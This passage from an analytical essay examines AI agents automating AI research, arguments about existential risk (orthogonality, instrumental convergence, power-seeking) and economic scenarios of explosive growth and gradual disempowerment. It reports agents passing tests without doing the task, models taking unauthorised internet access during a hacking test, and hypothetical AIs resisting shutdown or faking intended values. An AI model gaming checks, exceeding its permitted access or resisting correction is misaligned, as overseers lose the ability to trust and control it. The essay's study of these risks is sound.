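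Even at the same 50% level, two hours is far less than 12, probably because the tasks differ. A benchmark task is self-contained and has a clear test for success, while a researcher's request may depend on millions of lines of company code and on requirements that nobody wrote down. METR also timed people who were new to the material. A researcher who knows the system finishes sooner, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company.

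Automatic scoring also overstates the agents' abilities. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's longest tasks to be illegitimate, because the agent had found a way to pass the test without doing the task. In another METR study, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. OpenAI's numbers are therefore a better guide to how much research work an agent can take over, while METR's are better for comparing successive models.

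### Experiments with a score, and questions without one

Agents do best when someone has set the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the Mythos Preview result as a 52-fold speedup of real training, since it depends on how much waste the original program contained. The comparison with a skilled person is sounder because both started from the same code.

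In a more ambitious test, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem: how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reached when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 50%. Two researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

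The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this was real research. But two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is the difficulty with small experiments that we would expect from the compute bottleneck.

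Agents did badly when there was no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the result as they would a submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

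The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Each finished with hours left and more than half of its model budget unspent, although its paper had not met its own standard.

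The agents' most telling failure was that they responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the experiment. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. Over dozens of revisions, the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. Evidently, current models could recognise bad research, at least when asked to review it, but could not fix it.

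Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor had also already said publicly that he expected AI to behave like a normal technology. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, and saw nearly all the same ones. The result is good evidence about AI in the middle of 2026, but stronger models have come out since, so it supports little beyond that.

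### Who still chooses the direction

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, showed various models only what had come before, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that the models' judgement is as good as the researchers', because the 129 moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes.

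Accounts from inside the companies agree that people still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

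By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day, according to the company's first report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting, but the company had also acquired much more compute, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

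OpenAI also asked its specialists who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some of those working on the first stage had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones. Research can speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction, and in principle it could even pass the threshold for a runaway. One first-stage researcher claimed to still judge better than the AI which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

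## Ethical arguments about risk and what they require

Whether faster AI research is dangerous depends on what the resulting systems do and who controls them. One argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe. Another is that even a small chance of human extinction justifies a large effort to prevent it. Critics of both reply that talk of a singularity already harms people by drawing attention away from the injuries AI causes now and giving developers an excuse.

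### Why a clever machine need not be a good one

The argument about wrong goals begins with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. He understood intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and that skill can serve any end. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still aim only to make as many paperclips as possible.

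The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström distinguish a strong version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, in which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Neither version implies that harmful goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a possibility and then using it as if it were a probability. The criticism is fair, so the argument needs some further reason to expect harm.

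Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered the argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that aims to prove theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or buy computing power. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. An agent would also have a reason to keep its goal from being changed. A paperclip maximiser that switched to protecting ecosystems would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the switch.

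For this to lead to loss of control, the AI must also be able to win a conflict with people. Bales and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The AI might be far better than humans at tasks such as persuasion or weapons design. There might be so many copies of it that their numbers made up for modest ability. Or people might hand over power voluntarily, as an army might by letting AI control its drones. Once AI systems had enough power, they might take resources that people depend on, or disable people who could interfere.

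A company might build such a system without meaning to, because developers don't always get the behaviour they intend. In one case, they rewarded a program for points to train it to win a boat race, and it steered in circles collecting points without winning. Another program learned to collect apples and avoid monsters. Shields helped it do this, but it went on collecting them in places with no monsters. Such failures are harmless in a game, and testing may catch them, but testing is less reassuring if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

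### How strong is the pull towards power?

Resources are useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that an agent will try to take them from people. Suppose an agent will complete its task with a probability of 95% if it stays within its permissions, and 99% if it first seizes more computing power. If the attempt fails, people shut it down. Seizing the computing power is worthwhile only if the chance of getting away with it, *q*, satisfies

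0.99*q* > 0.95,

so *q* must be above about 96%. Now suppose the task is so hard that the agent has only a 10% chance of completing it by permitted means. The same attempt is then worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 10%. An agent that cares only about its task has most reason to break the rules when the task is nearly impossible without doing so, or when nobody can stop it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may predict little, because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical.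 It examines the leading defences of the thesis, including several mathematical theorems, and concludes that none supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

This matters for the singularity because a superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to have a good chance of gaining absolute power. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to what might happen after an intelligence explosion than to what an AI office assistant will do next year.

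### Müller and Cannon's objection

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument about wrong goals relies on an ambiguity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity.

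They accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means different things in them. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the orthogonality thesis, it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. If a superintelligence has every human ability to a higher degree, it should be able to reflect on its goals and change them too.

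A defender could answer that instrumental intelligence is enough to make AI dangerous. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes a threat because it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer's reasoning is no longer limited to chess. An ordinary chess program has no information about electricity or even what the pieces look like. They ask why a system that can work out that killing its opponents would help it win could not reason a little further and recognise that some things matter more than winning.

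Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that an AI could certainly consider changing its goal, but doubts that it would go through with the change. To decide whether another goal is better, the AI needs a standard, and the only one it has before the change is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser would compare the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the one it has. It could understand human ethics perfectly well without acting on it.

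Häggström allows an exception. Suppose a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. So final goals can change, but in this case the change does not come from moral insight.

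Häggström says moral insight would protect us only if three disputed philosophical claims were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. Even then, the moral truth would have to favour keeping humans alive. Bostrom considered the case where pleasure is the only good. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be a very inefficient use of it.

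Häggström admits that this defence is somewhat circular. He assumes that a superintelligence could have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. Bales and colleagues reply more simply that many people in history have had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their aims in the way Müller and Cannon describe.

That reply seems sufficient. Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't complete the argument if it is true only of instrumental intelligence. But the argument needs only a reasonable chance that some generally intelligent system will keep a harmful goal. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably removes harmful goals, and they claim only that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and possibly revise them.

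*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so intelligence always comes with values. A single-minded paperclip maximiser may be unlikely, but values that serve an organism's own survival can still lead it to harm its competitors. AI training also selects for high scores rather than for survival, and people sometimes choose poor measures to score.

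### Whether trained systems have goals of this kind

All these arguments assume that advanced AI will have goals and pursue them consistently. AI researcher Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the case for existential risk, and several of them concern this assumption.

The word "goal" covers very different kinds of behaviour. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score:

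choose *a* to maximise Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) U(*s*),

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s* and U(*s*) is the score of that outcome. Many such agents would have a reason to control anything that could affect the score. At the other extreme is a thermostat, which also brings about a particular result but never looks for new ways to do it. A maximiser with the same aim might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 20°C.

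Grace suggests that many useful systems could be closer to the thermostat. A household robot could consist of a huge number of reflexes, each moving its body in a certain way in a certain situation. Together they would keep the house tidy, but the robot would not search for strange new ways to keep it tidy or try to make itself more consistent. Companies also have a commercial reason not to build maximisers if they are dangerous and hard to direct. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways.

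Others argue that an inconsistent system would tend to correct itself and become more like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this always works. A system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem and decides that oranges and pears are equally good, its preferences are still circular. She thinks changes that increase consistency are probably more common, but nobody has shown whether, or how quickly, they would produce a dangerous agent.

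Events since 2022 have filled part of this gap. Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the early GPT models, which turned an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies have instead put enormous effort into agents, which, unlike thermostats, look for another route to their goal when one fails. But an agent's goal normally comes from a user and ends with the task, whereas the paperclip maximiser's goal is permanent and unlimited.

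Even a consistent agent is dangerous only if its values are bad enough. Human values vary, and most people would not think a future run by somebody with slightly different values was a catastrophe. Grace asks how far an AI's values would be from those its developers intended, and how big a gap would be catastrophic. Some writers think human value is fragile, because a future with everything we value except, say, variety might be worthless. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned values from many examples might likewise get them nearly right.

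The analogy is good evidence that AI can learn to recognise what people value, but weaker evidence that AI will act on it, because a developer can see the nose in a picture but can't see what a model would do with much more power. Grace herself mentions the worst case, in which a system understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. Ordinary failures are already common enough to study. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that developers do not fully control their agents, but not that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

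### When a small chance is enough

People who doubt much of this may still think the danger is worth guarding against. Müller, who does not believe in the singularity, says that someone convinced by the arguments against it could still be wrong, and that such a great risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. This is a good reason to discuss the risk, but not enough to justify spending a great deal of money on it.

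Let *p* be the probability that AI will cause human extinction if nobody makes the extra effort, *f* the fraction of this probability that the effort would remove, and *N* the number of lives at stake. The expected number of lives saved is

*p* × *f* × *N*.

There are about 8 billion people alive. If *p* is 1% and the effort removes a hundredth of the risk, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $10 billion, that is $12,500 a life, which most governments would consider cheap. If *p* is one in a billion, the same effort saves 0.08 of a life in expectation, and almost anything else would be a better use of the money. The argument works for a small probability such as 1%, but not for every probability above zero.

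It can work for far smaller probabilities if *N* includes people who have not been born. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, even the one-in-a-billion risk gives an expected saving of 100,000 lives. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously, may accept this result. Many others see it as a reason to distrust the calculation, much as they distrust Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every earthly consideration.

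Most people who take the danger seriously don't rely on tiny probabilities. Häggström rejects arguments like Pascal's and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, cited by Bales and colleagues, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. But even if an estimate of 10% were ten times too high, *p* would still be 1%.

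The value of *f* gets less attention, and nobody has measured it. It could even be negative, since a slowdown by careful companies might let careless ones take the lead. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a hundredth. On average it removes only 0.2% of the risk, so the expected benefit falls from 800,000 lives to 160,000. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero, however terrible extinction would be.

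In *AI Dangers*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin (2017) objected to the precautionary argument, saying that the case for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". Many threats are logically possible, they argued, and people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of its causes to decide how to respond to one. They thought that scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence, which they considered exceedingly improbable for the foreseeable future.

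Dubhashi and Lappin were right about what a response to the risk requires, but their estimate of how large it is has become outdated because it depended on the limits of AI in 2017. A lack of understanding is a reason to begin with measures that improve understanding, such as research on how models behave, before trying expensive ones that might backfire, but it doesn't show that a risk is small. Dubhashi and Lappin welcomed work that based its concerns on real machine-learning systems.

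David Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence applies only to claims of runaway growth. If he is right, people should lower *p* by whatever part of it they had attributed to an intelligence explosion. The remaining risk could come from AI that improves steadily until people can no longer control it, or from large numbers of less capable systems.

### The harm done by talking about it

The last argument applies to people who discuss the singularity, whether or not it ever happens. AI already affects who gets a loan, a donated organ or bail, and the people affected often can't find out how the system reached its result. Müller discusses such cases along with surveillance, manipulation and bias. He reports the view that we need an ethics for the "small" problems of actual systems more than the "big ethics" of existential risk. Dubhashi and Lappin name job loss as the real and substantial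 threat.

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil examined the academic side of this debate. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly literature, Scopus and Web of Science, with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts. Closer reading eliminated another 29. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers left and recorded how it defined AI, what it said about dates and probabilities, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

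Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed. Many papers presented AI as a rival that would overtake humans. A large share linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Calculated probabilities and dates were very common, and the reviewers thought these made guesses look precise. Almost no paper discussed the investment, chips, data centres or politics that AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible prospects that governments should prioritise.

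Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the literature is useful, but it doesn't refute the best arguments in it. Bales and colleagues, for instance, say explicitly that their argument does not require AI to become conscious. Bareis and colleagues' search also left out blogs, books and papers not published in journals, where much of the debate takes place. They acknowledge that critical views seem to appear outside the two databases they searched, and that this limits what they can conclude. All 81 papers predate AI's rapid progress in 2025 and 2026.

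More importantly, a review of papers can't show whether they distract anyone. Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken from another or from a present problem. That is true of a legislator's time, but less clear for attention as a whole, because alarm about extinction may make people more interested in AI's other effects. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure whether coverage, funding or legislation on present harms fell when interest in extinction rose.

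The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 makes the complaint about excuses easier to examine. Some people interpreted it as a model pursuing its assigned score, and others saw an early loss of control.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter favour the first interpretation. Their article for the University of Sydney says that the models simply optimised for the test they had been given, and that the incident was a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI. They argue that saying an agent went "rogue" blames the technology and excuses the company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, complains that people who use the word can't tell autonomy from a faulty reward function.

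In the second group, Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, saw agents that would "grab useful resources" when it suited their purposes. He says in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the resource was internet access this time and might later be energy or computing power. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

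The two interpretations are compatible. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what an agent might do to achieve an assigned goal, and it doesn't require the agent to have a will of its own. Models that took unauthorized access to raise a score are a small example. But this happened during a hacking test with weakened safeguards, so it is poor evidence that AI will develop lasting aims or resist people in ordinary use.

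Riemer and Peter are right that OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the barrier that failed, but this doesn't show that fear of losing control helps companies escape blame. California's SB 1047, which Bareis and colleagues cite as an example of alarm about existential risk shaping policy, would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. After the July incident, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to require companies to include a shutdown mechanism in their AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

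The two concerns need not compete when the same measures serve both. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, makes the best case for this, although she strongly dislikes talk of what a model "wants". In *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, published in The Indian Express, she says such talk leads people to look for a solution in technical research on AI's goals. If they look at the company instead, they ask for tests before release, duties to report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm. She does not want the technical work without enforceable rules. Those rules would help someone harmed by a careless product this year and make people more likely to notice a dangerous system in time. The concerns still compete for research money and for the time of the few officials who understand the technology.

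### What has to be true

The extreme form of the argument about wrong goals holds only if developers build systems that pursue goals persistently in new situations, some of those goals conflict with human survival, people fail to notice or correct them, and the systems can overcome resistance. An intelligence explosion would make the last two conditions much easier to meet, because it would leave less time for correction and make the systems far more capable. But control could also pass to many copies of a less capable AI, or to systems that people had gradually put in charge. Müller and Cannon agree that highly capable AI could do very significant damage without general superintelligence or a singularity if people design or use it badly. The claim that AI could cause extinction is the part of the argument that depends most on superintelligence.

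The precautionary argument does not depend on a singularity either. It requires a risk whose probability isn't vanishingly small, whatever the cause, and some measure that is more likely to reduce that risk than increase it. The argument has to count future generations if the probability is one in a billion, but not if it is 1%.

The distraction argument requires evidence that attention to remote dangers reduces action on present ones, but so far its supporters have mostly assumed this. The argument would be much weaker if a singularity were close, because the danger would no longer be remote. The complaint that talk of a singularity gives companies an excuse would still apply, since a company would be just as responsible for a dangerous system it built.

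## Economic arguments about risk and what they require

Economic arguments about risk concern what companies, governments and workers might do once machines can replace human labour, rather than what AI systems with wrong goals might do to people. Most of these arguments would therefore apply even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Growth when machines replace labour

In most models of economic growth, the supply of workers sets a limit. A country that saves more can build more machines, but each new machine adds less when the same people have to operate all of them. If machines could also do the people's jobs, the limit would disappear. Suppose an economy reinvests 30% of its output, each machine produces its own cost every year, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by

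0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2,

or 20% a year, and output doubles in less than four years. Growth could be faster still if the machines also did research, provided the returns to research held up.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth after full automation to rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing power, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. That is about ten times as fast as world output has grown in the past. They assume that energy and other inputs won't hold growth back.

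The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked how anyone could tell whether such growth was coming. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, divided the economy's inputs into information capital, meaning computers and software, and everything else, which he treated as labour. Output then grows at the rate

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L.

Here g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour, g_A is the rate at which capital improves, and α is roughly capital's share of income. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also determined whether AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1, the economy becomes information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and the slow growth of labour limits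 the growth of the whole economy.

In one simulation, Nordhaus kept labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too high to fit on his chart. He counted growth above 20% a year as an economic singularity, which the simulation reached once capital's share passed about 80%.

### Six tests and their later readings

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of it ending around 2014.

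| What an approaching singularity should show | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but on the recent trend it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
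| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes, but the threshold is more than a century away |
| Productivity accelerates outside the information industries, where official statistics might have hidden the gains | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one, because past trends can't show what will happen if AI crosses some threshold of ability next year. The two positive results are also weak evidence, since, as he acknowledged, capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers.

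Nordhaus published the study in a journal in 2021, and it became a starting point for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates a set of indicators every month. On 1 July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. In an earlier version of the tracker, the lab warned that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

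Productivity is the indicator people argue about most. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated American productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. His evidence was that the economy kept growing at a healthy pace while adding only 181,000 jobs. The Washington think tank CSIS interprets similar figures less optimistically in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In the boom of the late 1990s, output itself accelerated to about 5% a year. After the financial crisis of 2009, measured productivity rose because working hours fell faster than output, and CSIS finds that the present looks more like 2009. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Even if Brynjolfsson is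 right, growth of 2.7% doubles productivity in 26 years, which is an excellent rate but far below Nordhaus's threshold.

### The tasks that hold back the rest

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects AI to be as big a revolution as the industrial one but doubts the growth rates that Silicon Valley predicts. In an early 2026 interview with Mounk, he said that economists look for weak links, such as the clinical trials that would delay even a brilliant drug designer. Mounk recalled Sam Altman predicting in about 2018 that robots would be building homes in three to five years. They aren't, and Mounk thinks zoning rules and permits limit housing more than any lack of building skill.

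A weak link matters more as everything else improves. Suppose people spend half their income on things that AI can make and half on things that only people can provide, and always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the old basket costs 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it did, so people can afford about 1.8 times as much. But 91% of their spending now goes on things that only people can provide. Another tenfold fall in the price of what AI makes raises the total only to 1.98 times the original, and no improvement in AI can raise it above 2.

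Economists call this shift in spending the Baumol effect. Nordhaus found that it had slowed American growth by only about 0.1% a year. This is some reason not to exaggerate the effect, though no past technology has made half of the economy's goods and services ten times cheaper in a few years.

The objection applies only while some essential tasks still need people. Nordhaus gave the example of pilots. Cutting the crew from two to one doubles the output of each pilot, while cutting it from one to none means that pilots no longer limit output. An economy that is 95% automated could therefore behave quite differently from a fully automated one. New tasks may also appear as fast as machines take over old ones, as they have throughout the history of automation. Nordhaus thought that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, because the machines would also do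 the work of automating them.

### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all work, expect explosive growth but think the idea of an intelligence explosion is mistaken. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. He expects very clever AI, like engines, to be one of many changes that matter.

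They also expected the change to take decades. They counted the main abilities AI had gained, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning, and estimated that a new one had appeared about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in training compute. Compute had already grown by nine or ten powers of ten, and they thought the world could afford only three or four more before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable part of its output. At the past rate, that growth would add one more ability. Erdil guessed then that AI would do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045. His current estimate is somewhat earlier.

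The count is rough, because dividing the abilities more finely would give a different rate. AI has also since improved faster than this reasoning suggested. Their main point, which doesn't depend on the dates, is that explosive growth requires machines that can replace people across the economy and multiply quickly, and that machines of roughly human ability would be enough.

An intelligence explosion could also come without explosive economic growth. Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion that a technology usually raises productivity very fast once it becomes worth adopting, and then the gains end. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found this pattern. If AI works the same way, a leap in its intelligence might produce many separate bursts of growth in different industries, with no simple relation to how intelligent the models had become.

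### Wages and ownership

Explosive growth could make nearly everybody richer, or only the people who own the machines. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital eventually receives almost all income, yet by year 80 wages are growing at 200% a year, because a tiny share of an enormous output is still a lot. Suppose workers now receive 60% of income and the economy grows tenfold. Their total pay doubles if their share falls to 12%, but halves if it falls to 3%.

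The favorable result comes from an elasticity of 1.25, at which machines are imperfect substitutes for people. Growiec and Prettner consider machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. People could then find work only by being cheaper than machines. If a machine can do a job for $5 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, so the wage has to fall as the machine gets cheaper.

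Falling wages would not make everyone poor if everyone owned a fair amount of capital, or if governments taxed income from capital and shared it out. The argument about distribution therefore depends on who owns the machines as well as on what the machines can do. Software may concentrate ownership further, because a company with the best system can run copies of it on all the hardware it can get.

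The evidence from 2026 concerns a much earlier stage. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI*, an October paper from the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, although total headcount showed no discernible drop. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

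These results are reasonably consistent with one another if companies first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. They could also reflect higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Garicano argued for caution, telling Mounk that translators' work had not declined, although everyone had expected them to suffer first. He added that radiologists spend only about 30% of their day looking at scans, so a machine that reads scans perfectly does not replace them.

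Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. A month later, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement calling for action on AI and jobs. Their alarm may be justified, but a gap in young people's employment is far less severe than a collapse in wages.

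### Losing influence without a takeover

A person whose income came entirely from the state or from shares might live well but have less power than a worker has now. Workers can strike because employers need them, and governments have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines did all this work, institutions would have less need to serve people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* and summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to happen in three areas.

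In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, without any sudden seizure of power. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then managers, until human choices hardly affect what companies do. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses to hold their attention. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy with little democratic control. Changes in each area reinforce those in the others.

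Growiec and Prettner explain why people might go along with handing decisions to AI. A company that lets AI set prices and choose suppliers makes decisions faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a manager. The slower company may want to keep people in charge, but it loses customers until it copies its rival. Each step saves somebody money, though few people would have chosen the final result. Growiec and Prettner also expect the handover to be irreversible, because AI would keep improving much faster than people.

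Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that nobody in these scenarios resists as society slides towards catastrophe. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He thinks the future depends partly on how people interpret AI. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Beliefs about AI could likewise produce protest movements, strict laws in some countries and rapid adoption in others, long before machines do all the work. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity, because the expectation of a technological singularity could alone cause it.

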